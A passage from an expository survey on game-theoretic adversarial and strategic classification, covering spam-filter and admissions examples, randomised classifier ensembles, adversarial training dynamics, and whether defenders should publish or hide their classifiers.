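$$f(x')-c(x,x').$$

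Contestant values acceptance 2 more than rejection, so he will give up as much as 2 to be accepted. Jury wants to give people the label that fits their original features.

Suppose each extra point on a test costs an applicant 0.1 in coaching, and anyone can afford up to 20 extra points. A college that requires a score of 80 then admits exactly the applicants who would have scored at least 60 without coaching. Hardt and colleagues show that a similar approach works whenever the cost is separable, meaning it has the form $\max\{0,\,b(x')-a(x)\}$. Here $b(x')$ can be read as what the new features require and $a(x)$ as what the old ones already provide. The best classifier is then a threshold on $b$, and Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal one from examples. For arbitrary costs, finding even an approximately optimal classifier is computationally intractable.

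The mail operator's best error doubled from 0.133 to 0.267, but the college loses no accuracy because its deserving applicants respond too. If legitimate senders could also lower their scores by 0.2, a threshold of 0.2 would bring the operator's error back down to 0.133. But a third of legitimate mail would then get through only because its senders had disguised it, just as applicants who would have scored between 60 and 80 have to pay for coaching to get a place they merited anyway. Jury's payoff doesn't include the senders' effort or the applicants' coaching fees.

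### Payoffs that are not opposite, with any classifier allowed

Dalvi and colleagues fixed the type of filter in advance, and so did Brückner and Scheffer. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, let the defender choose any rule whatever for labelling a finite set of possible behaviours. With probability $p$ she faces an attacker, and otherwise a normal user, whose behaviour follows a fixed distribution that both players know. The players move simultaneously. An attacker who chooses behaviour $v$ gets

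$$U_A=R(v)-c_d\cdot\mathbf 1[v\text{ is flagged}],$$

so he keeps his reward $R(v)$ even if the defender catches him, but then pays a cost $c_d$. The defender gets

$$U_D=-U_A-\frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa}\cdot\Pr[\text{a normal user is flagged}],$$

where $c_{fa}$ is the cost of a false alarm. This suits a malicious app that earns money until the app store removes it. Dritsoula and colleagues say themselves that it doesn't suit spam that a filter blocks before delivery, since such spam earns its sender nothing.

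The players' payoffs aren't exact opposites, because false alarms hurt the defender without helping the attacker. But the attacker's actions don't affect the false-alarm term, so adding it to his payoff doesn't change which attack he prefers. The resulting game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria. In this case, at least, Vorobeychik is right that the difference from a zero-sum game matters less than it seems.

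The defender's strategy affects the attacker only through the probability that each behaviour is flagged. Dritsoula and colleagues show that, at equilibrium, this probability never falls as the behaviour's reward to the attacker rises (leaving aside behaviours that normal users never show). The defender can produce any such pattern by drawing a threshold at random and flagging every behaviour whose reward reaches it, so she loses nothing by using only these threshold rules. With ten yes-or-no features, this reduces her choices from $2^{1024}$ rules to 1,025.

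Number the possible rewards $r_1<r_2<\dots$ in increasing order. Within the range of thresholds that she uses, she picks threshold $r_i$ with probability

$$\beta_i=\frac{r_i-r_{i-1}}{c_d}.$$

An attacker who moves up from $r_{i-1}$ to $r_i$ gains the difference in reward, but his chance of detection rises by $\beta_i$. The resulting increase in his expected penalty equals the gain, so he is indifferent between the two. In one numerical example, each additional hit on a target adds 1 to the attacker's payoff and detection subtracts 120, so each threshold inside the range has a probability of 1/120.

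The attacker mostly copies normal users, but only among the most rewarding behaviours. Except at the ends of this range, he chooses each reward level with a probability proportional to how often normal users produce it. This makes the defender's expected gain from flagging a behaviour equal to her expected loss from false alarms.

Unlike most real detectors, this defence ranks behaviour by how much an attacker would gain from it. A standard method such as logistic regression draws a boundary of a fixed shape, and Dritsoula and colleagues point out that training cannot make that boundary optimal if the attacker's reward has a different shape.

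### What if the payoffs are wrong?

All of these defences depend on numbers that somebody has to supply, such as the 20 that a spammer earns, the cost of coaching or the reward $R(v)$. They are therefore all open to Biggio and Roli's objection that real attackers follow no agreed rules and may have different goals from those in the model. Dalvi and colleagues had a related complaint about equilibria. They thought it "highly unrealistic" to assume that the opponent plays optimally, and noted that standard game theory gives no guidance when he doesn't.

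In the threshold game, suppose the operator commits to a threshold of 0.2 because she thinks spammers can lower their scores by 0.2. If they can lower them by 0.3, her error is 0.367, whereas a threshold of 0.1 would have given 0.333. If they don't evade at all, her error is 0.267 instead of 0.133. In this example, overestimating the spammers raises her error more than slightly underestimating them.

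The game Dritsoula and colleagues study is equivalent to a zero-sum game, so the defender's equilibrium strategy also maximises her worst-case payoff. An attacker who behaves irrationally or runs a badly tuned script can't reduce her expected payoff below its equilibrium value. She still needs to know the rewards and costs.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (Roussillon and Loiseau, 2021) relaxes this requirement. The defender doesn't know which type of attacker she faces, only the possible types and the probability of each. A type specifies how much the attacker gains from each possible attack if it gets through and how much he loses if it is detected. These amounts can differ for every attack, which removes the assumption that an attacker keeps his reward after detection. Roussillon and Loiseau call that assumption unreasonable for bank fraud.

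A game in which players have beliefs about each other's payoffs is a Bayesian game. The best defence is still a random choice among threshold rules, and the number of parameters that describe it doesn't grow with the number of possible inputs. The defender can therefore fit these parameters to labelled data without knowing in advance how normal users behave, how common attacks are, or how likely each type is. Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the method with simulations, including a credit-card fraud game built from a public dataset.

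I think this is a good but incomplete reply to the part of the objection about payoffs. The defender still needs upper and lower bounds on what each type of attacker can gain. Roussillon and Loiseau argue that these are easy to find in many applications, because they are the most damage an attack can do when undetected and when detected. They also assume that the attacker's gain equals the defender's loss, or is at least proportional to it. This is convenient for a bank, which may have little idea what a fraudster wants but can estimate what a fraud would cost it. The assumption is less convincing when the attacker's gain has little to do with the defender's loss.

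The part of the objection about rules still stands, because Roussillon and Loiseau's defender can be unsure what an attack is worth but must know the set of possible inputs and the list of attacker types before the game begins. When spammers started putting their text into images in 2005, they used an input that was not in any text filter's set, and a better estimate of their payoffs would not have added it.

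## Does an equilibrium exist, and does the defender have to randomise to reach it?

The threshold game had no pure Nash equilibrium because the spammers disguised mail only when doing so would get it past the filter. Researchers studying image classifiers have found much the same with neural networks in place of a single threshold, and several advise the defender to choose among classifiers at random. Whether that is good advice depends mostly on how many classifiers the defender can run on each input and how much the attacker loses when an attempt fails.

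### The game as a formula

The defender wants the classifier with the smallest worst-case error:

$$\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf 1[h(x')\neq y]\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of classifiers the defender can choose from, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The maximum comes after the minimum, so the attacker picks his changes knowing $h$. He can never do better by moving first. If the error is the same whoever moves first, and both players have a best move, those moves form a Nash equilibrium.

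In the game between the mail operator and the spammer, each of the spammer's two tricks gets past only one of the operator's two checks. With fixed moves, the player who moves first always loses, but if that player chooses by tossing a fair coin, half the spam gets through, whoever moves first.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many moves has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. His theorem doesn't directly cover neural networks, whose parameters can vary continuously, but it does apply if both players are circuits of limited size.

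### Why fixed choices don't settle

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, study the game with two labels and an attacker who can move each input by at most $\epsilon$. They assume that examples of both labels can occur anywhere in the input space. They also penalise the attacker for altering inputs, so he maximises the error minus $\lambda$ times the share of inputs he alters, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. (Another version penalises the average distance he moves them instead.) Without this penalty there can be a trivial equilibrium in which he pushes every input towards the boundary whether or not it helps, like the spammers who lowered every score out of habit.

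With the penalty, the attacker alters an input only if this causes a mistake, and the argument from the threshold game still applies. All the spam within $\epsilon$ of the boundary crosses it, leaving only legitimate mail in that strip, so the defender does better by moving the boundary. This happens whichever classifier she starts with, so no pair of fixed strategies is stable.

Pinot and colleagues conclude that no deterministic classifier can withstand every attack. This is true, but a defender can still have a best fixed choice, even if that choice isn't stable. For example, the operator's best commitment was a threshold of 0.2, although she would have abandoned it as soon as the spammers stopped disguising their mail.

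Their other theorem is about mixtures of classifiers, in which the defender draws one classifier at random for each input. Here $h_1$ is any fixed classifier, and $h_2$ is the best response to the best attack on $h_1$. If the defender uses $h_1$ with probability $\alpha$, where $\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda) < \alpha < 1$, and $h_2$ otherwise, the attacker's best payoff is strictly lower than against $h_1$ alone.

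Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3 and $\alpha$ is 0.8. An attack on a vulnerable input earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 against $h_1$ alone, but only 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 against the mixture, because $h_2$ labels the altered input correctly. A change that fools only $h_2$ would earn 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so the attacker has no reason to make it. The defender gains because the penalty $\lambda$ applies to every attempt, including the ones that fail. If $\lambda$ is close to 0, $\alpha$ has to be close to 1 and the guaranteed improvement shrinks to almost nothing.

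### An equilibrium when both sides randomise

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, remove the penalty and let the attacker randomise too. Their defender chooses a probability distribution $\mu$ over classifiers. Their attacker chooses $Q$, an altered version of the data distribution in which labels stay the same and no input has moved by more than $\epsilon$. They prove that

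$$\inf_{\mu}\,\max_{Q}\ \mathbb E_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h,x,y)\big]=\max_{Q}\,\inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb E_{h\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(h,x,y)\big].$$

Such a game has no duality gap, meaning that an attacker who must choose before seeing anything does as much damage as one who already knows the defender's odds. The proof works because the expected loss is linear in both $\mu$ and $Q$, and because the set of possible $Q$ is convex and compact (roughly, closed and bounded). The loss must be nonnegative and bounded, and must take the higher value wherever it jumps as the input varies. A loss that counts mistakes meets these conditions if an input exactly on the boundary counts as a mistake.

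The attacker always has an optimal strategy in this game, but the defender may only have strategies that come arbitrarily close to optimal. Meunier and colleagues show that an exact equilibrium exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, or if the set of parameters is compact and the loss takes the lower value wherever it jumps as the parameters vary. A loss that counts ties as mistakes generally doesn't meet this last condition.

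An example with three points on a line shows why the defender may need to randomise. Half the inputs have the label −1 and sit at 0. The others have the label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. One classifier outputs +1 only to the left of −1/2, and the other only to the right of 1/2. Against either one alone, the attacker can cause an error on every input. If the defender chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, the attacker can still cause an error on every +1 input by moving it to 0. But he has to move each −1 input to one side or the other, and it is then misclassified only half the time. The risk (the expected error under attack) therefore falls from 1 to 3/4. The attacker has to choose the side at random too. If he always moved the −1 inputs to the right, the defender would use the left-hand classifier and cut the risk to 1/2.

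An earlier paper on spam, *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues, 2016), starts from the simultaneous game of Brückner and colleagues but lets each player randomise, choosing a distribution over moves from a fixed family of distributions. In the main case, the filter's weights and the altered messages follow normal distributions, and the players choose the means and spreads. An equilibrium exists if each player's expected cost is continuous and has no separate valleys as that player's own choices vary. The proof of uniqueness needs a condition much like the earlier one on $\rho_L\rho_S$, with costs that curve upwards strongly enough to outweigh the players' influence on each other. The paper's support vector machine meets the existence condition but not the uniqueness one, because its objective puts no penalty on the constant term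 in the score.

Rota Bulò and colleagues report better trade-offs between detection and false alarms than earlier secure classifiers on handwritten digits, spam and malicious PDF files, including against attacks they hadn't planned for. The equilibrium may not require randomness, though. Their learner's loss is convex in the weights, so the average loss over a spread of filters is never lower than the loss of the average filter. A learner free to reduce the spread to zero will do so, and any remaining randomness comes from the ranges the designer allows. This fits a result of Meunier and colleagues, who show that deterministic classifiers already close the duality gap when the loss and the set of classifiers are convex. They add that no convex loss is a faithful substitute for counting mistakes under attack, so randomness is needed again when the goal is to minimise mistakes.

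### When a coin toss helps

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, work out exactly when mixing two given classifiers helps the defender. Suppose the defender uses $f_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and $f_2$ otherwise. Each input then falls into one of five categories.

| What the attacker can do with this input | His chance of success |
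|---|---|
| Fool either classifier, but never both with one change | the larger of $\alpha$ and $1-\alpha$ |
| Fool both with one change | 1 |
| Fool only $f_1$ | $\alpha$ |
| Fool only $f_2$ | $1-\alpha$ |
| Fool neither | 0 |

The mixture's risk is the average of the right-hand column, weighted by how common each kind of input is. As a function of $\alpha$ it consists of two straight lines that meet at 1/2, so it is lowest at 0, at 1/2 or at 1. The defender should toss a fair coin or not toss one at all. Write $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ for the risks of the two classifiers on their own, and $p$ for the share of inputs in the first row. The coin beats the better classifier exactly when

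$$p>|\eta_1-\eta_2|,\qquad\text{and the risk is then}\qquad \tfrac12(\eta_1+\eta_2-p).$$

In the operator's case all three quantities are 1 for spam, which gives a risk of 1/2. If instead the classifiers have risks of 0.5 and 0.6, choosing between them by coin flip lowers the risk from 0.5 to 0.4 when $p$ is 0.3, but raises it to 0.525 when $p$ is 0.05. For the filter with one threshold, $p$ is zero because lowering a score helps the attacker against every threshold, so choosing the threshold at random can't beat a fixed threshold of 0.2.

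The condition casts doubt on the experiments of Pinot and colleagues. They compared their mixture with adversarial training, which trains a classifier on examples that an attack has altered to be as damaging as possible. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, they reported that the mixture labelled 55% of attacked images correctly, against 42% for a single adversarially trained classifier. The mixture used an adversarially trained classifier with probability 0.8, and otherwise a second classifier trained to undo attacks on the first. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, an attacker can fool that second classifier on every image.

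Arithmetic shows that 55% is then too high. If the first classifier was no more robust than the one in the comparison, an attacker could fool it on at least 58% of images. By attacking the first classifier on those images and the second on the rest, he succeeds at least 0.58 × 0.8 + 0.42 × 0.2 = 54.8% of the time, so the mixture can't have been right more than about 45% of the time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, later trained their own version and tested it with two stronger attacks. Its accuracy was 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for a single adversarially trained classifier. The close match with the arithmetic is partly luck, since they trained different networks.

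With more than two classifiers, the possible gain is larger. Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that if the classifiers' risks are $\eta_1 \le \dots \le \eta_M$, the risk of any mixture is at least the smallest of the ratios $\eta_k/k$ and at most the risk of its worst member. A mixture of four classifiers that each fail on half of inputs could in theory have a risk as low as 0.125, if no single change to an input ever fooled more than one of them.

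In practice, changes that fool one network often fool another. Dbouk and Shanbhag train their classifiers one after another, each on attacks against the whole mixture so far. With four medium-sized networks, this raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 52.1%. Four networks that they trained separately, with no attempt to make them different, reached 51.4%, so diversifying the networks added less than one point. The bound would allow 87% for four networks as robust as the first.

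### Replacing the coin with a vote

The operator's coin toss lets half the spam through. She would stop all of it if she ran both checks and blocked any message that failed either one, and she tosses a coin only because she lacks the resources to run both. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco-Heredia et al., 2023) shows that something similar holds whenever there are two labels. For every randomised classifier, there is a deterministic one with no greater risk.

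The argument is short. Let $q(x)$ be the probability that the randomised filter blocks $x$, and for each number $t$ between 0 and 1 consider the fixed rule "block if $q(x)>t$". For a legitimate input, the worst chance of a wrong block is

$$\max_{x'\in S(x)}q(x')=\int_0^1\mathbf 1\big[q(x')>t\ \text{for some }x'\in S(x)\big]\,dt.$$

The right-hand side is the fraction of values of $t$ for which the fixed rule can go wrong. The same holds for spam with $1-q$ in place of $q$. So the risk of the randomised filter is the average risk of the fixed rules, and at least one of them has a risk no higher than that average.

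With $t$ at 1/2 this is an ordinary majority vote, but another value may be better. In the example with three points on a line, the fair coin outputs +1 half the time on the outer parts of the line and never in the middle. If $t$ is below 1/2, the rule outputs +1 on both outer parts and the attacker beats it on every input, so its risk is 1. If $t$ is 1/2 or more, the rule always outputs −1 and its risk is 1/2. The average of these two risks is 3/4, the same as the coin's risk. The defender therefore does better by always answering −1 than by using the equilibrium mixture. She needs a coin in Meunier and colleagues' example only because she is limited to two classifiers.

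The fixed rule has two drawbacks. It may not belong to the set she can choose from, since a vote among linear classifiers usually isn't linear. She also has to run every classifier in the mixture to compute $q(x)$. Dbouk and Shanbhag compared their mixture of four networks with MRBoost, which deterministically combines all four outputs. Accuracy under attack was practically the same, 52.13% for the mixture and 52.15% for MRBoost, but the mixture needed a quarter of the computation per image.

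The attacker's penalty reconciles this with the result of Pinot and colleagues, who can improve any deterministic classifier by mixing. Suppose a successful attack is worth 1, each attempt carries a penalty of 0.3, and the best change fools a randomised filter half the time. An attempt is then worth 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 to the attacker. The corresponding fixed rules are fooled either always or never, so he earns 0.7 against half of them and doesn't try against the rest, for an average of 0.35. Only the randomised filter makes him incur the penalty on failed attempts, because he can't predict which ones will fail.

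The same thing can happen in strategic classification. Suppose a college has time to verify only one of two credentials per applicant, a place is worth 2 to an applicant, and faking a credential costs 1.5. If applicants know which credential the college verifies, every unqualified applicant fakes it and gains 0.5. If the college tosses a coin to choose, faking one credential has an expected benefit of 1 and costs 1.5, while faking both has a benefit of 2 and costs 3, so nobody fakes either. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) gives conditions under which the best randomised classifier is more accurate than the best deterministic one. It can never be less accurate, because a deterministic classifier is a special case of a randomised one.

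### Attackers who try again

So far each attacker has had one try per message. If the operator tosses a fresh coin every time and the spammer sends the same padded message five times, the chance that at least one copy gets through is

$$1-\left(\tfrac12\right)^5\approx 0.969.$$

If the filter catches a message with probability $p$, it catches all $N$ copies with probability $p^N$. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. They propose drawing the random numbers once and reusing them for every decision. The filter then catches either every copy of a message or none, so the probability of catching them all, averaged over possible draws, stays at $p$ however many copies the spammer sends. With an unlucky draw, every copy of a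 particular message gets through, which can be worse than drawing new numbers each time.

The remedy protects against an attacker who keeps sending the same thing, but it can help one who experiments. If the operator tosses her coin once and sticks to the result, a spammer who tries padding and then disguise is certain to get through by the second try. If she tosses again for each try, the spammer has only a 75% chance of getting through in two tries. Both defences eventually fail if the spammer can keep trying without penalty.

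Lucas and colleagues tested their idea on randomised smoothing. This defence makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs one classifier on all of them and takes a majority vote. The vote already removes most of the randomness, and with enough copies the outcome is practically fixed. If the classifier is right on 60% of noisy copies, a decision based on one copy is right on all five of an attacker's tries about 8% of the time. A vote among 101 copies is right about 98% of the time, and right on all five tries about 90% of the time.

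For each CIFAR-10 test image, Lucas and colleagues ran the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies and divided the results into votes of different sizes. They compared this with "deterministic smoothing", which adds the same set of noise patterns every time. In all cases the randomised version became less accurate than the deterministic one as the number of tries grew, even with 100 copies per vote, as in the original design. Against an attacker who optimises one altered image, the two versions did equally well once each vote used about five copies. They conclude that the protection comes from combining many answers and not from the randomness.

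Their results for another defence, DiffPure, are less clear. DiffPure adds noise to an image, then uses a generative model to remove the noise along with any adversarial changes. With fresh noise, it labelled 88% of attacked images correctly. This fell to 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% with two alternating patterns, while three patterns matched the result for fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues stress that most of the robustness remains without randomness, but a 21-point loss is large. Alternating among three patterns also doesn't solve the retry problem, since an attacker can send the same image three times to have it processed with each pattern.

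Fixing the noise also loses randomised smoothing's certificate that no small change can alter the answer, because the proof relies on fresh noise. The fixed noise is in effect a secret key if the attacker doesn't know it. If he knows it in advance, he only has to beat those particular patterns, although knowing them didn't help him in these experiments.

Randomness also makes defences harder to test. An attacker who searches step by step for a damaging change gets different answers to the same query, so a weak defence can look strong until someone averages over many draws. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a randomised defence also test a deterministic version.

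### Does training find the equilibrium?

The defender can know that an equilibrium exists without knowing how to reach it. The usual method is adversarial training, in which she attacks her current classifier, trains on the altered inputs, and repeats the process on the new classifier. If each side plays its best response in turn, the game can cycle, as it did with the operator and the spammer. Self-play training of language models uses a similar loop.

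*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan et al., 2022) shows that this can happen even with linear classifiers, in a game where a pure equilibrium exists and is robust. In a small example of the same kind, each input has a label $y$ (1 or −1) and two features, $x_1=0.4y$ and $x_2=0.1y$. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.2, which is enough to reverse the sign of the second feature but not the first. The classifier predicts the sign of the score $x_1+wx_2$, and the learner picks a weight $w$ between −1 and 1 to push the scores as far as possible towards the correct labels.

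| Weight $w$ on the second feature | Score towards the correct label after the best attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −0.1 |

Suppose the learner starts with $w=1$. The attacker lowers the two features to $0.2y$ and $-0.1y$. The second feature now has the opposite sign to the label, so the learner's best response is $w=-1$. The attacker then raises the second feature to $0.3y$, and the classifier gets every input wrong. She retrains to $w=1$, and the cycle repeats. At the equilibrium, she ignores the second feature and he sets it to zero, which gives her no reason to start using it. Alternating best responses never reach this equilibrium, although the average of her weights over the cycle equals the equilibrium weight.

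Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, find a different fault. A learner can't easily minimise the number of mistakes, because it changes in jumps, so she minimises a smooth loss that is always at least as large. Lowering this upper bound also limits the mistakes. But adversarial training makes the simulated attacker maximise the same loss, and he can raise an upper bound without causing any mistakes.

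An attacker who maximises a classifier's loss can pick a change to the input that fails to cause an error, even when another change would succeed. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. With ten labels, one change might leave the true label with a probability of 0.3 and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. The loss is then 1.20, but the classifier still picks the true label, because each of the others has less than 0.08. Another change might leave the true label with 0.45 and give 0.55 to one other label. The loss is then only 0.80, but the classifier picks the wrong label.

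Robey and colleagues therefore give the players different objectives. The learner still minimises the smooth loss, while the attacker looks for the change that puts some wrong label furthest ahead of the true one. In their experiments, this attack did as well as leading attacks, and sometimes better. Classifiers trained against it were about as robust as ordinary adversarially trained ones, but they avoided "robust overfitting", in which robustness on new images declines late in training.

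Xie and colleagues found that whether the mixture from Pinot and colleagues beat a single adversarially trained classifier depended on the attacker's objective. Against an attack that maximises cross-entropy, the mixture's accuracy was 53.3% and the single classifier's was 49.7%. Against an attack that targets the gap between the scores of the true label and the other labels, the mixture's accuracy fell to 45.2%, below the single classifier's 48.1%. The mixture had trained on cross-entropy attacks and was good mainly at resisting those.

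Training a mixture is harder still. Meunier and colleagues give algorithms that provably find the best probabilities for choosing among a fixed, finite list of classifiers, but when the classifiers must also be trained, they use a version without a guarantee. They reported a gain of more than one percentage point over adversarial training. When Xie and colleagues tested that version with four networks, it scored 47.3%, slightly below the single classifier's 47.6%.

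Xie and colleagues' own method also keeps several networks and adjusts both their parameters and their odds. After each round, if network $j$ has average loss $L_j$ on the attacked images, its probability changes according to

$$w_j\ \leftarrow\ \frac{w_j\,e^{-\eta L_j}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{-\eta L_k}},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Networks that do badly under attack gradually lose weight. The attacker randomises too, sampling changes in a way that favours those with a high loss. Both sides' strategies are averages over all the rounds so far, which is what would have stopped the cycle in the example with two features. Xie and colleagues prove that an idealised version, which runs in continuous time with a smooth loss, converges to a mixed equilibrium.

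With four networks, the method was 49.4% accurate under the combined attacks, 1.8 points better than a single adversarially trained classifier, and a point better on unaltered images. Each training step took about four times as long. But to save time and memory, Xie and colleagues had the attacker respond only to the latest mixture rather than to the average of all earlier ones, so the proof doesn't cover the version that produced these results.

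## Should the defender publish the classifier, commit to it or hide it?

Credit bureaus keep their scoring rules secret, while most research on strategic classification assumes that everybody knows the rule. An operator can also publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the classifier without revealing it. The choice depends a lot on who reacts to the classifier. Secrecy helps for as long as it lasts if only spammers react, but it can backfire if honest applicants do too.

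### What secrecy costs when honest people respond too

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, start from the game between Jury and Contestant but stop Contestant from seeing the classifier $f$. Each applicant sees how $f$ labelled some other people, trains an estimate $\hat f$ on those examples, and changes his features to satisfy the estimate. Write $\Delta_g(x)$ for the features he presents if he believes the classifier is $g$, and $h(x)$ for his correct label. Jury's error is then

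$$\mathrm{err}(f,g)=\Pr\big[f(\Delta_g(x))\neq h(x)\big],$$

and the price of opacity is $\mathrm{err}(f,\hat f)-\mathrm{err}(f,f)$, the additional error that comes from hiding $f$ instead of publishing it.

Suppose a college wants to admit everyone who would score at least 60 without coaching. Applicants can afford up to 20 points' worth of coaching, so the college sets the cutoff at 80. Uncoached scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. If the college publishes the cutoff, it makes no mistakes. If it hides the cutoff and applicants think it is 78, those with uncoached scores between 58 and 78 pay for coaching up to 78 and fail. Those between 78 and 80 also fail, because they think they don't need coaching. The college therefore rejects every deserving applicant whose uncoached score is below 80. They make up 20% of all applicants, although the applicants' estimate of the cutoff mislabels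 only 2% of scores.

If applicants think the cutoff is 82, the damage is much smaller. Those between 60 and 62 give up because 82 looks out of reach, and the rest overshoot and get in. So an applicant who knows his estimate is rough should aim a few points high. In the main experiments of Ghalme and colleagues, applicants trust their estimates, which probably makes secrecy look worse than it would with more cautious applicants.

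Call the set of people whose result depends on whether the college publishes $E$. Everyone in $E$ gets in if the college publishes and fails if it doesn't, because anyone who can afford to pass by acting on a wrong estimate can also afford to pass by acting on the right one. Secrecy therefore only turns acceptances into rejections. This is good for Jury when the person is unqualified and bad when he is qualified. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the price of opacity is positive whenever

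$$\Pr[x\in E]>2\,\mathrm{err}(f,f).$$

The proof uses the fact that Jury already misclassifies the unqualified people in $E$ when it publishes, so they make up at most $\mathrm{err}(f,f)$ of the population. If $E$ makes up more than $2\,\mathrm{err}(f,f)$, most of the people in it are qualified, and secrecy does more harm than good.

The condition is sufficient but not generally necessary, and the price can also be negative, meaning that secrecy reduces the error. Suppose a college ignores coaching and sets its cutoff at 60. If it publishes the cutoff, everyone above 40 gets in and the error is 20%. If it hides the cutoff and applicants think it is 58, the undeserving ones all fall short and the error is zero. Secrecy helps this college because its cutoff doesn't account for coaching. The college with a cutoff of 80 had already allowed for coaching, so its accuracy depended on applicants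 knowing how much coaching they needed.

The mail operator's case is different because legitimate senders don't respond to her filter. Everything in $E$ is then spam, so for a given filter the price of opacity can't be positive. With her threshold at 0.4, her error was 0.333 against spammers who knew it. If they think it is 0.35, some of them give up unnecessarily and the error falls to 0.283. If they think it is 0.45, all their disguises fall short and the error is 0.133, the same as if nobody had tried to evade. I don't think the case for transparency in strategic classification carries over to spam, at least for accuracy.

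Ghalme and colleagues also used 20,222 records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform, to measure how much accuracy a classifier designed to withstand gaming loses when it is kept secret. They simulated how applicants would change six features, such as available credit and the size of the loan. When each applicant had seen only a few other people's results, secrecy lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. When each had seen 4,096, the loss was still about 4 points. The correct labels were the platform's own risk scores, so these figures don't measure how many loans people would have repaid.

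Much of the harm fell on the applicants. When they had few examples to learn from, the hidden classifier refused roughly half of the creditworthy applicants whom a published one would have approved. The dataset includes the social network of Prosper's users, so Ghalme and colleagues could also let people learn only from their friends and their friends' friends. One user would have got her loan if she had reported her features unchanged. But almost all her contacts had been refused, so she misjudged what the lender wanted and made changes that led to a refusal.

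Hiding the classifier can increase the defender's mistakes even when the game repeats and applicants learn from earlier rounds. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, study applicants who know only the classifiers of earlier rounds. These applicants respond to a weighted average of those classifiers, in which each one's weight is multiplied by $\gamma$ every round. In the worst case, the defender makes $1/(1-\gamma)$ or $k_{\text{in}}$ times as many mistakes as when she publishes, depending on the situation. Here $k_{\text{in}}$ is the largest number of different starting points from which people can arrive at the same final features. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, the first factor is 10.

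The second factor arises because the defender can learn less from her mistakes when the rule is hidden. Someone who knows the rule and can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the defender sees his real features. Someone with an outdated idea of the rule may change his features for nothing, and then she can't tell which of up to $k_{\text{in}}$ starting points he came from. These are worst-case results for learners that don't randomise, in a setting where some fixed classifier would have made no mistakes, so they don't show how many extra mistakes secrecy causes in a typical year.

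### Telling part of the truth

The defender can also reveal partial information about the classifier, for example by telling job candidates which topics an interview will cover. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models this with people who start with shared beliefs about which classifier the defender uses. The defender announces a set of classifiers that must include the real one. People then rule out every classifier outside the set, rescale the probabilities of the rest, and choose the features that maximise their chance of passing minus the cost of the change.

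One of their examples is an exam with a cutoff of 50, with scores rescaled here to points out of 100. Passing is worth 1 to a candidate, minus 0.01 for each point the candidate adds to their unaided score. Anyone who would score at least 30 unaided is qualified. There are two candidates, one who would score 0 unaided and one who would score 40. Both believe that the cutoff is 10 with probability 0.2, 50 with probability 0.1 and 70 with probability 0.7.

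| What the examiner announces | Unqualified candidate (0) | Qualified candidate (40) |
|---|---|---|
| The cutoff is 50 | Raises score to 50, passes | Raises score to 50, passes |
| Nothing | Raises score to 70, passes | Raises score to 70, passes |
| The cutoff is 10 or 50 | Raises score to 10, fails | Raises score to 50, passes |

In the last row, the candidates believe the threshold is 10 with probability two thirds and 50 with probability one third. For the unqualified candidate, stopping at 10 is worth 0.667 − 0.1 = 0.567 and reaching 50 is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so he stops at 10. The qualified candidate needs only ten more points to be certain of acceptance, so she makes the effort. Partial disclosure therefore leads to two correct decisions, while each of the other two policies leads to one wrong decision.

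The announcement is true, but it works by making a false belief more attractive. The unqualified candidate loses 0.1 on preparation that could not have been enough. The examiner also has to know what candidates believe, because small differences in those beliefs can change what they do. If this candidate had thought the two remaining cutoffs equally likely, he would have put the value of stopping at 0.4 and gone on to 50.

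Cohen and colleagues also prove a more general result for exams whose cutoff is at least as strict as the real standard. Whatever people believe, as long as they give the true cutoff some probability, publishing it minimises the share of qualified people who fail, because anyone who wouldn't make the effort when success is guaranteed won't make it when success is only likely. Announcing nothing never lets a larger share of unqualified people pass than publishing does. So a defender who mostly worries about rejecting good candidates should publish, while one who mostly worries about accepting bad ones has a reason to withhold some information. Finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, but takes at most on the order of $n^3$ steps if people consider $n$ cutoffs equally likely.

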